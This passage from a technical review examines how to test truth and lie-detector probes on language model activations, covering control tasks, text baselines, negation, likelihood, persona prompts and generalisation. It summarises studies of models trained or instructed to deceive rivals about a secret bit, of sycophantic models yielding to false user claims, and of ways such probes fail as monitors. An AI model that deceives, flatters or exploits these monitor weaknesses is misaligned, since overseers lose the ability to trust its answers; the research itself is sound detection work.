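A random-label baseline keeps the real activations but replaces the labels with random ones. How the researcher assigns them determines what the test can detect. If the researcher shuffles labels row by row, copies of the same sentence get conflicting labels, so memorising them no longer helps, and the score will be close to 0.5 even on a benchmark full of repeated rows. Copies keep consistent labels if the researcher instead flips a coin once per fact to decide which of its two answers counts as "true". A probe that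 memorises sentences would then score about 0.92 on the 78 facts, even though the labels are random.

The researcher also has to refit the probe to the new labels. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the labels of the test rows and got average AUROCs between 0.495 and 0.502. Any fixed set of scores has an expected AUROC of exactly 0.5 when the labels are random, so this check can't expose a shortcut. Methods whose scores they attribute to the text also passed it.

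Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned fixed random labels into a general method. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it in every sentence. A probe can learn this only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They then defined

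selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored about the same on parts of speech (97.3%) but 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to limit what a network memorises, did not reliably raise selectivity.

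Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. The probe on ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than the probe on its second, but the second layer's probe was 5.4 points more selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which could explain that probe's slightly higher accuracy.

A control task for answer tokens gives each capital a label by coin flip:

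| Statement | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | 1 | 1 |
| The capital of Egypt is Paris | 0 | 1 |
| The capital of Egypt is Cairo | 1 | 0 |
| The capital of France is Cairo | 0 | 0 |

With 30 balanced capitals and a fifth of the rows held out at random, a held-out answer also appears in a training row 80% of the time. Memorising words can therefore give a control accuracy of at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. A token lookup would reach that accuracy but get only 10% on the real labels, for a selectivity of −80 points.

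Suppose a probe gets 95% on the real labels and 85% on the control labels, a low selectivity of 10 points. Memorising each word's label would give only 10% on the real task, so the probe can't have reached 95% that way. Low selectivity means that a probe can memorise words, but the researcher still has to check whether it did. If the split holds out all rows with the same answers, every probe gets 50% on the control labels and selectivity adds no information.

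Researchers can design control labels to test for any shortcut they suspect a probe is using. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, copied activations from a model's written reasoning into a prompt that asks for the answer alone, and trained probes to predict which activations would make the answer correct. Activations from early positions in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than those from late positions, so a probe could do well by detecting position. As a control, they assigned each position a random label, shared by all activations at that position. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 on the real labels and 0.615 on the control labels. In a stricter control, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate,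 and the average fell to 0.552. For a truth benchmark, the equivalent would be to shuffle labels within each relation or template.

### The objection to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be bad at a control task. They treat probing as measuring how much information the activation R contains about the label T:

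I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label T before seeing the activation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a balanced true/false label, H(T) is one bit. A probe's prediction error can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the probe with the lowest error gives the best estimate, however complex that probe is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has learned the task and an activation that encodes the answer.

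They suggest comparing inputs instead of probes. A control function c removes part of the activation, for instance by replacing it with a vector for the word alone, and the gain is the information lost by doing so:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

For a truth benchmark, c(R) can be the answer token. If the wrong answers come from a separate pool, the token determines the label, so the rest of the activation cannot add information and the gain is zero. If each capital appears once as a right answer and once as a wrong one, the token gives no information about the label, and the gain can be as high as one bit. If the builder draws each wrong answer at random from the other 29 capitals, the token gives about 0.24 bits on average, so the gain is at most about 0.76 bits.

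Pimentel and colleagues made this comparison for BERT, another early language model. They found more information about parts of speech in BERT's activations than in vectors for the words alone in only five of eleven languages.

They also acknowledge an awkward consequence of their argument. The sentence determines the activation, so the activation can't contain more information about the label than the sentence does. A sufficiently powerful classifier could learn everything from the raw text, and another language model more or less does. The interesting question is then how easily a simple probe can extract the label, which their measure doesn't cover.

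For truth probes, the objection seems right about selectivity but less convincing about complexity. Held-out answers show more directly than selectivity whether memorising words produced the score. But with only a few hundred rows, a more complex probe can more easily fit accidental patterns in the training set, which makes its score harder to interpret. Comparing a linear probe with baselines on the same held-out facts avoids most of the dispute.

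### When the text matches the probe

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gives in to a user who insists on a false claim or an opinion. They balanced the average length of the conversations and used the same set of phrases for the user's pushback. Then they trained a TF-IDF classifier on the text of the responses alone:

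| Model and type of sycophancy | Probe AUC | TF-IDF AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, factual | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-3-12B, opinion | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinion | 0.92 | 0.84 |

For Gemma, the gap on factual claims is too small to show that the probe detects more than the wording. This may not be a flaw in the dataset, because a model that gives in tends to write something like "You are absolutely right", so the wording is part of the behaviour. By contrast, nothing in the word "Paris" makes it a correct answer, so a text classifier that did this well on true and false statements would be much stronger evidence of a shortcut.

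Probes outperformed text baselines in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026), which labelled requests to AI assistants by whether each one needs outside information, whether it needs further processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. Probes on four models got all three labels right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the test requests. The best of three text baselines, which included a modern sentence-embedding model, got 86.0%.

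They also wrote 220 requests with misleading words. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but gives the number of cables in the request itself. On these requests, the probes scored 58.2% to 62.3%, and the best text baseline scored 38.6%. The probes' scores fell by more than 30 points, so they seem to rely on surface cues too, but their lead over the baseline more than doubled. The labels aren't about truth, but the design would suit a truth benchmark because misleading cues separate a probe from its baseline better than more rows without them would.

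### Comparing the probe with the best baseline

A reasonable rule is to compare the probe with whichever baseline scores highest on the same held-out facts, and to credit the probe only if the 95% confidence interval for the probe's score minus the baseline's is entirely above zero. The researcher should choose the baselines in advance and tune them as carefully as the probe. If the researcher picks the best layer for the probe, they should also pick the best layer for the probe on the untrained network.

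Because both classifiers run on the same rows, only the rows on which they disagree matter. Suppose that, out of 100 independent test rows, the probe alone is right on 14 and the baseline alone is right on 4. The difference is 10 points, and its standard error is

√(14 + 4 − 10²/100) ≈ 4.1 points

The interval runs from about 2 to 18 points, so the probe passes. For AUROC, or when several rows share a fact, the researcher can resample whole facts with replacement, recompute both scores each time and look at the spread of the differences between them.

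The rule is uninformative when the baseline is close to the ceiling. The baseline scores 0.973 on HaluEval QA, so even a perfect probe would lead by only 0.027, and a probe could gain that much by measuring answer length more precisely. The researcher then needs pairs for which the baseline scores the false answer higher. On those pairs, a probe that depends on the same cue should score below 50%, while a probe that detects truth should do about as well as before.

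## Separating truth from likelihood, negation and instructions

A probe may rely on a cue that no text classifier measures, such as the probability the model assigns to a sentence or whether an answer follows an instruction. Pairs in which that cue favours the false answer can also reveal this.

If every true sentence in a training set is also likely and every false one unlikely, fitting a probe to the labels "likely" and "unlikely" gives exactly the same weights as fitting it to "true" and "false". The researcher can't tell from these data whether the result is a truth probe or a likelihood probe. Testing on more pairs of this kind doesn't help, because the two sets of labels match there too, so the researcher needs a test set in which they differ.

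The result is easiest to read if every true sentence is unlikely and every false one is likely. A truth probe then has an AUROC close to 1, while a likelihood probe has an AUROC close to 0 because it ranks almost every false sentence above almost every true one. A score near 0.5 means the probe detects neither property, or responds to both and the effects cancel. A high score rules out only likelihood as an explanation.

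*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists eleven properties other than truth that would let a probe score well on simple facts, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that a builder can separate all of them from truth, because the sentences needed are often ones that nobody can label with confidence. Negation is one of the easy cases, because adding "not" to a simple fact reverses its truth value and leaves no doubt about the label.

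### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on negated versions of the general scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 0.5. The accuracies were:

| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after adding negated company statements to the training set |
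|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |

A classifier that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 1 − 0.826 = 0.17 on the negated facts at the last layer. The actual classifier scored 0.408, so it responded to the negation in some way, but not correctly. Adding 550 negated statements about companies, along with the original facts, raised accuracy only slightly above chance.

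These results show that the classifiers had learned something other than truth, but are weaker evidence about the model, because all three layers are among the last nine and some of the statements are ambiguous. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves give the example "Humans have five senses", which many scientists would dispute.

They also tried contrast-consistent search, using a sentence and its negation as the two versions. The probes met the method's two conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one, so the probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Subtracting each group's average didn't prevent this, perhaps because the small neural network that produced these figures could use other differences between the groups. With pairs of the same kind,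 however, *Truth is Universal* got 84.8% accuracy from contrast-consistent search on topics outside the training set, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on their city statements alone, then on those statements together with their negations. Adding the negations improved scores on other datasets, mainly because the probes now worked on negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One, such as truth, correlates positively with the label in both sets. The other, such as close association between the city and the country, correlates positively with the label in the plain statements and negatively in the negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements can use either feature or both, but the association doesn't help a probe trained on both sets.

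The same reasoning applies to opposites that don't contain "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements about numbers separated along one direction, and "smaller than" statements along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both sets separated along the same direction. Training on both sets improved the probes' accuracy on other datasets too.

### Two directions instead of one

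*Truth is Universal* turns this explanation into a formula. Label a statement τ = +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and give it a polarity p of +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The activation is then approximately

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, t_G is the general truth direction and t_P is the polarity-sensitive truth direction. Least squares finds the two directions by making the total squared difference between the formula and the real activations as small as possible. For four sentences about Paris, the formula gives:

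| Statement | τ | p | Activation minus μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |

t_P is positive whenever the city is in the country, whether or not the sentence is true. So t_P behaves as Marks and Tegmark's "close association" would.

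A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction t_G + t_P. Along that direction, a true negated statement outscores a false one by

(t_G + t_P)·2(t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The affirmative probe therefore works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, fails if they are equally long, and ranks the statements backwards if t_P is longer. That would explain why the directions for plain and negated city statements in LLaMA-2-13B are opposite in early layers and line up only in later ones. The association would be stronger at first, and the general direction would be stronger later.

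Difference of means recovers t_G if the training set has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, because the positive and negative t_P terms then cancel within both the true and the false average. With three affirmative statements for every negated one, they don't fully cancel, and the result is 2t_G + t_P.

At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. On topics outside the training set, t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones, as the formula predicts. Logistic regression on the same mixed data separated the statements about as well as t_G, so the choice of training sentences seems to matter more here than the fitting method. Negated statements needed a slightly different threshold, which is why the paper's classifier also uses a direction for polarity.

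The title's claim of universality rests partly on similar plots for models from several families. To count the directions, the paper averaged the activations for true and false statements separately in each dataset, which removes most variation unrelated to truth. Two principal components then explained more than 60% of the remaining variation, and adding German sentences or sentences joined by "and" or "or" revealed no clear third component. But six topics with two polarities provide only twelve independent true–false differences, which are too few to rule out further directions, and the paper claims only that there are at least two.

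There is also direct evidence that other directions carry information about truth. When the researchers removed the first two directions from the activations for the city statements, a new probe could still separate the true statements from the false ones, but it didn't work on other topics. A probe can therefore score well on a single-topic benchmark without using either of those two directions.

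The builder can add negations to a paired benchmark by inserting "not" before the answer in both sentences, which makes "The capital of France is not Paris" false and "The capital of France is not Berlin" true. The 78 facts then give 312 distinct rows instead of 156. Each pairing of country and city appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, so how well the two match no longer predicts the label. A rule that adds one number for a matching answer and another for the word "not" gets at most three of each fact's four sentences right. The builder should also have the model label the negated sentences as true or false, since a probe may fail on a sentence simply because the model misinterprets it.

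### Likelihood

Negation reverses likelihood too. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark's correlations between truth and log probability, which are strongly positive for affirmative statements, turn negative for negated ones:

| Topic | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
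| Spanish translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A likelihood probe should therefore do well on the affirmative sets and worse than chance on the negated ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on a dataset called "likely", which has no true or false labels. It contains 10,000 texts of up to 100 tokens generated by LLaMA-13B. The final token of each text was either the model's most likely choice or its 100th most likely, and the probe had to distinguish the likely endings from the unlikely ones. One of the unlikely texts is a programming question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together".

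These probes were accurate on some sets, such as the Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide. They did worse than chance on others, especially those where likely sentences tend to be false. Probes trained on statements and their opposites did much better overall, which is good evidence that the activations contain information about truth beyond how likely the text is.

Despite that evidence, some truth probes may still track likelihood. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may fail on the negated sets because it tracks likelihood or because it detects association. Negated sentences can't distinguish these two explanations, since "France" is both the likely word after "Paris is not in" and the country associated with Paris. To separate them, a builder has to change how likely an answer is without changing the fact or its words, for example by putting the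 question in a conversation where wrong answers are expected.

### Familiarity

A probe may also give high scores to sentences about familiar things. Paired facts are a poor test of this because they all concern real countries, books or planets. "The capital of Talvoria is Ostrem" names an invented country and city, so the model has no fact to learn. A probe with a single threshold still labels the sentence true or false.

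Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing probing methods make three flawed assumptions. Their alternative, sAwMIL, has more than two classes, so it can put statements that are neither true nor false in a separate class. It combines multiple-instance learning, in which one label covers a whole group of items, with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to decide when a classifier is confident enough to assign a label. If the items in a group are the activations at all of a statement's tokens, the researcher doesn't have to choose one token in advance.

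Even with an ordinary two-class probe, invented statements help interpret low scores. A low score could mean that a sentence contradicts something the model has stored, or only that the model has no record of it. If low scores mean contradiction, sentences about Talvoria should score between the true and the false ones, because they contradict nothing the model has stored. If low scores mean unfamiliarity, the invented sentences should score at least as low as "The capital of France is Berlin", in which both names are familiar. As with distractors, the invented names should have as many tokens as the real ones.

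A low score for invented sentences wouldn't prove that the probe is flawed. A researcher who wants to flag everything the model doesn't know to be true may prefer that result, but should describe the probe as separating known truths from everything else.

### Instructions and personas

In a chat, the true answer is usually also the one that follows the instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, September 2026) examines how probes behave when the true answer goes against the instructions. Three chat models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 personas who reject the facts, such as a believer in a flat Earth or a medieval physician. An answer counts as false if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if it fits the persona. Von Klinski and colleagues kept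 only questions on which the assistant's answer was also factually correct.

Most probes from earlier work scored well on the 8,916 answers. But every false answer came from a persona and every true one from the assistant, so a probe that only detected whether a persona was answering would also have scored well. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. This also made the true answer less likely than the false one, and it followed the prompt's instructions less closely.

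They then built three smaller sets, each designed to set truth against one property:

- Likelihood (200 rows): the conversation is a game with yes–no questions in which wrong answers earn points. After 16 rounds, nearly all with wrong answers, the model expects another. The wrong answer was the more likely one in every pair, with a probability of almost 100% on average, compared with about 1% for the right one.
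- Persona belief (200 rows): the system prompt describes someone called Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. It adds that the answer may agree or disagree with her. The two answers are 42 and 13.
- Compliance (400 rows): the prompt requires a particular format, such as a number in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. Other rows require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't reveal the label.

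All the probes are linear, and they differ mainly in their training data. Their AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts and their negations | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
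| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest (logistic regression) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful (principal components) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
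| Truthful and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |

The first row matters most for paired benchmarks, because its probe was trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish statements, including the negated ones. It scored 0.982 on the likelihood set, so it almost always ranked the unlikely truth above the likely falsehood. But it scored 0.070 on the compliance set, where a randomly chosen correct answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one only 7% of the time.

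A probe that scores that far below 0.5 must be responding strongly to something negatively correlated with truth in this set. Reversing its sign would raise the score to 0.930, but the reversed probe would label ordinary true statements false. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training chat models to be honest links falsehood with disobedience inside the model. The low likelihood of wrongly formatted answers might also contribute, but this probe's score on the likelihood set makes that a poor explanation on its own.

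The high scores on the likelihood set are also hard to interpret, because each question in the game comes with the correct answer in a line labelled "Factual assessment". A probe could score well by detecting whether the reply matches that line, without drawing on the model's stored knowledge.

More training data doesn't prevent the problem. The probe trained on truthful and false replies to the same prompt had the largest dataset, with 129,776 responses, and scored 0.032 on compliance. The results also depend on the model. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on simple facts scored 0.514 on compliance but 0.001 on persona belief, where it almost always scored Nora's mistake higher than the right answer. A researcher therefore has to repeat these tests for every model, even if the training set worked on another model.

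### A training set with the conflict built in

To repair the probe, von Klinski and colleagues added a third group of rows to the affirmative and negated statements. In these "forced-opposite" rows, the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. For instance, the prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both replies, with "Yes" labeled true and "No" labeled false. The model gave the instructed false reply more than 99% of the probability it split between the two, so the true reply in these rows is neither the instructed one nor the more likely one.

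The three groups have equal weight. The forced-opposite rows still need the other two groups, because in those rows alone "true" and "disobedient" are the same label. In the statements, the user asks for a fact, so the true reply is the obedient one. The obedient reply is therefore true in two thirds of the training set and false in one third. If activations followed the same formula as for polarity, the difference of means would still contain a third of the compliance direction. Von Klinski and colleagues used logistic regression, which can find weights that fit all three groups.

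On Llama, the repaired probe scored 1.000 on all three confounder sets. On the personas, it scored 0.976 when both answers followed the persona prompt and 0.980 when each answer followed its own prompt. On the two Gemma models, it scored at least 0.988 on the confounder sets and at least 0.900 on the personas.

Removing the changes one at a time shows what each contributed on Llama:

| Version | Both after the persona prompt | Persona belief | Compliance |
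|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, read at the last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Read at the marker that ends the turn | 0.898 | 0.465 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite rows added (cities and translations only) | 0.975 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement on the personas came from reading a different token. Only the forced-opposite rows fixed the compliance problem.

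The perfect scores on compliance and likelihood are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training set contains the same conflicts as the test sets. The persona results are better evidence, since no persona appears in training. Among the personas, the repaired probe scored lowest on fictional characters. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.693 for a British wizard from the Harry Potter books when both answers came after the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about these fictional worlds that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world. If so, familiarity is still a problem for the repaired probe.

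There are probably other confounds that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses the reply to "Did you lie?" passed all three confounder tests with scores of at least 0.990, but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

### Whether a score below 0.5 means the truth is gone

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training examples can make a truth probe score far below 0.5 on a model that deceives. A score that low is therefore not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

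The experiment is a game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Training rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new code, for example L for 0 and K for 1, so the letter of the answer doesn't reveal the bit. The probe predicts the true bit from the activation just before the model answers. In a paired benchmark, by contrast, the probe classifies an answer that is already in the text.

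With allies, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are always the same. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing". Fitting a probe to either label on ally trials gives the same weights and therefore the same scores. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, and reversing every label turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. Jayabahu writes the result as

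action/ally = 1 − truth/ally

Here truth/ally is the AUROC on rival trials of a probe fitted to the true bit on ally trials, and action/ally is the corresponding AUROC for the prescribed answer. The identity follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and layer. A truth score of 0.006 is therefore also a score of 0.994 for detecting the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu compared these probes with others fitted on ally and rival trials together, where the labels no longer coincide. The AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials, at the final layer, were:

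| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies only | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gives rivals the same answer every time | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the true bit was still linearly available in every case, even where the ally-only probe ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards, so a score below 0.5 doesn't show that the information is gone. The last row shows that aliasing in the training data doesn't always cause a reversal, but aliasing does leave open which label the probe will follow on new trials.

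High accuracy on truthful examples doesn't show that a probe tracks truth. Jayabahu fitted one probe on Llama-3.1-8B under a reference prompt and another under a different system prompt. Under the second prompt, both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Jayabahu acknowledges most of the result's limits. The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many training examples, so some of their advantage may come from the extra data. More seriously, the prompt states the bit, and the probe may be recovering a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so copying a single word can't explain the probe's success there. But no model deceived reliably in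 that version, so the main result still depends on the easier game.

The argument also applies to the compliance score of 0.070. The repaired probe scored 1.000 on the same rows, so Llama's activations contained information about whether the answer was correct, but the first probe's training set had failed to separate correctness from obedience. However, the two probes read different tokens and layers, so the comparison doesn't show that this information was available where the first probe read.

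Separating the labels requires reliably labeled examples of the model answering falsely. These are easy to get in a benchmark, where the builder writes both answers, but a researcher monitoring a deployed model may not yet have caught it deceiving anyone.

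## Testing the probe on other facts, other wordings and the model's own answers

A probe can pass the tests for negation and instructions and still work only on the kind of fact in its training set. To find out how well it generalizes, the researcher keeps its weights fixed and runs it on data increasingly unlike the training pairs: a new topic, new wording, other kinds of truth, and finally the model's own answers. Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, so the study has no such results for the 78 facts.

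### A new topic

Azaria and Mitchell's averages of 71% and 83% on held-out topics hide large differences between the topics. Servedio and colleagues reran that test, then repeated it with false statements that are harder to spot. The accuracies for Llama 2 7B at layer 16, always on a topic outside the training set, were:

| Held-out topic | Original statements | Harder statements, trained on the original ones | Harder statements, trained on harder ones |
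|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Inventions | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chemical elements | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Animals | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Companies | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A high score on a new topic rules out memorised facts and most memorised answer words. The same classifier averaged only 54% with activations from BERT, so wording that carries over between topics probably explains little of the result either. But likelihood and association could still explain it, because the false statements for these topics came from random substitution. For example, "The zebra uses flying for locomotion" is unlikely text as well as false.

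A low score, such as the 70% on chemical elements, could mean that the direction doesn't carry over to that topic or that Llama 2 7B never learned many of the facts. Fitting a second probe on the new topic helps distinguish between these explanations. If that probe also scores low on held-out facts, the activations probably contain no usable signal for the topic, which would explain the original probe's low score.

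Servedio and colleagues made the harder statements using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token))

N is the number of tokens, and P(token) is the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding text. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For each fact, they filled the template with every available value for that property and computed the perplexity of each sentence. They kept the fact only if the true sentence was among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, which they took as a sign that the model knew it. They then drew a false sentence from those with a perplexity below 1.1 times the true sentence's, favouring the lowest. If the true sentence had a perplexity of 20, the false one had to be below 22.

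False statements in the new set often have a lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that only detects likely text should do badly. The accuracy of the classifier trained on the original statements fell from 83% to 74%. Implausible false answers had therefore probably raised its earlier accuracy, but it kept most of its margin over chance without them. The results for single topics are less certain. For example, an accuracy of 58% on the 116 animal statements is compatible with guessing.

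### The same facts in other words

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether true and false statements remain separable when their wording becomes unusual. They used the True-False dataset and three sets of questions with answer options, and altered the text in five ways:

- typos, which produce sentences like "The captial of Frnace is Paris"
- stray punctuation
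- the inverted word order of Yoda, the Star Wars character
- machine translation into French and Spanish
- negation, which also reverses the label

They fitted a new probe to each altered dataset and tested it on text altered in the same way. The experiment therefore measures whether the activations still separate true statements from false ones, not whether a probe trained on clean sentences works on altered ones.

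On the original True-False statements, a linear probe, a small neural network and asking Llama 3.1 8B directly all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. All three got worse as the average perplexity of the altered text rose. The slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for asking the model. Since the model's own answers also got worse, it probably processes the altered text less well, which would explain part of the decline.

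The decline was steepest on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, with a slope of −1.76 for the neural network. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a slope between two standardised variables can't go below −1, so the scale is unclear and the slopes are useful mainly for comparison.

AUROC also declined on facts that the model knew. On MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly, it started higher but fell about as fast. AUROC didn't reliably fall more slowly for larger models. With the neural network, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slope (−1.53) and the much smaller Gemma-3 4B had the flattest (−0.07). Translation lowered AUROC sharply but hardly changed perplexity, so unfamiliar wording doesn't fully explain the decline.

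Negation had almost no effect on the neural network's AUROC. Haller and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed on negated statements because of the trained classifiers themselves, not the model's representations. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute such failures to the model instead. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated versions of the same facts, in six topics. The probes worked on none of the topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, and all six with the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B.

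Both sets of results fit the formula with a general truth direction and a polarity-sensitive one. In a weaker model, true and false negated statements may be separable, but along a different direction from affirmative ones. A probe trained on affirmative statements then fails on negated ones, although a probe retrained on negated statements succeeds.

Haller and colleagues left out natural paraphrases because they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. For 78 facts, a person can write them by hand. "France's capital is Paris" keeps the answer at the end, but "Paris is the capital of France" moves it to the start, so the probe should read the full stop in both. If the researcher also adds typos, they should keep them out of the answer, because a typo there could turn it into a different answer or split it into more tokens.

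It is worth testing both the original probe and a retrained one on the paraphrases. If only the retrained probe works, the activations still separate true from false, and adding more templates to the training set may fix the original probe. If both fail on facts that the model still gets right in the new wording, the signal was probably tied to the original wording.

### Other kinds of truth

Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on TruthfulQA and the same average on the other eight.

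They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, from three other kinds of task. Difference of means now averaged 70% and logistic regression 69%, compared with 65% for asking the model. The variety of the training data mattered much more than the amount, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. With Mistral-7B, difference of means reached 77%. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that these models may contain a universal boundary between true and false.

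That conclusion is too strong for two reasons. First, GPT-4 wrote false answers for both training and test datasets, so a probe could have learned GPT-4's style. Style can't explain all of the transfer, because difference of means also averaged 68% on three sentence-completion datasets that come with their own wrong options. Second, those three datasets ask for the sensible ending to a story or the likely next event, so a probe that succeeds on them may be detecting whether an answer fits its context rather than whether it is true.

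Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, separated kinds of truth more carefully. Their datasets cover five:

- definitions, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical facts
- logical inferences
- facts about fictional worlds, such as who carried the Ring to Mordor
- ethical judgements, where the "true" items describe acceptable behaviour

In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of these datasets also worked well on the others. The layer and fitting method were chosen by how well probes transferred between these same datasets, so the scores are probably a little too high. The pattern is unlikely to depend on that choice.

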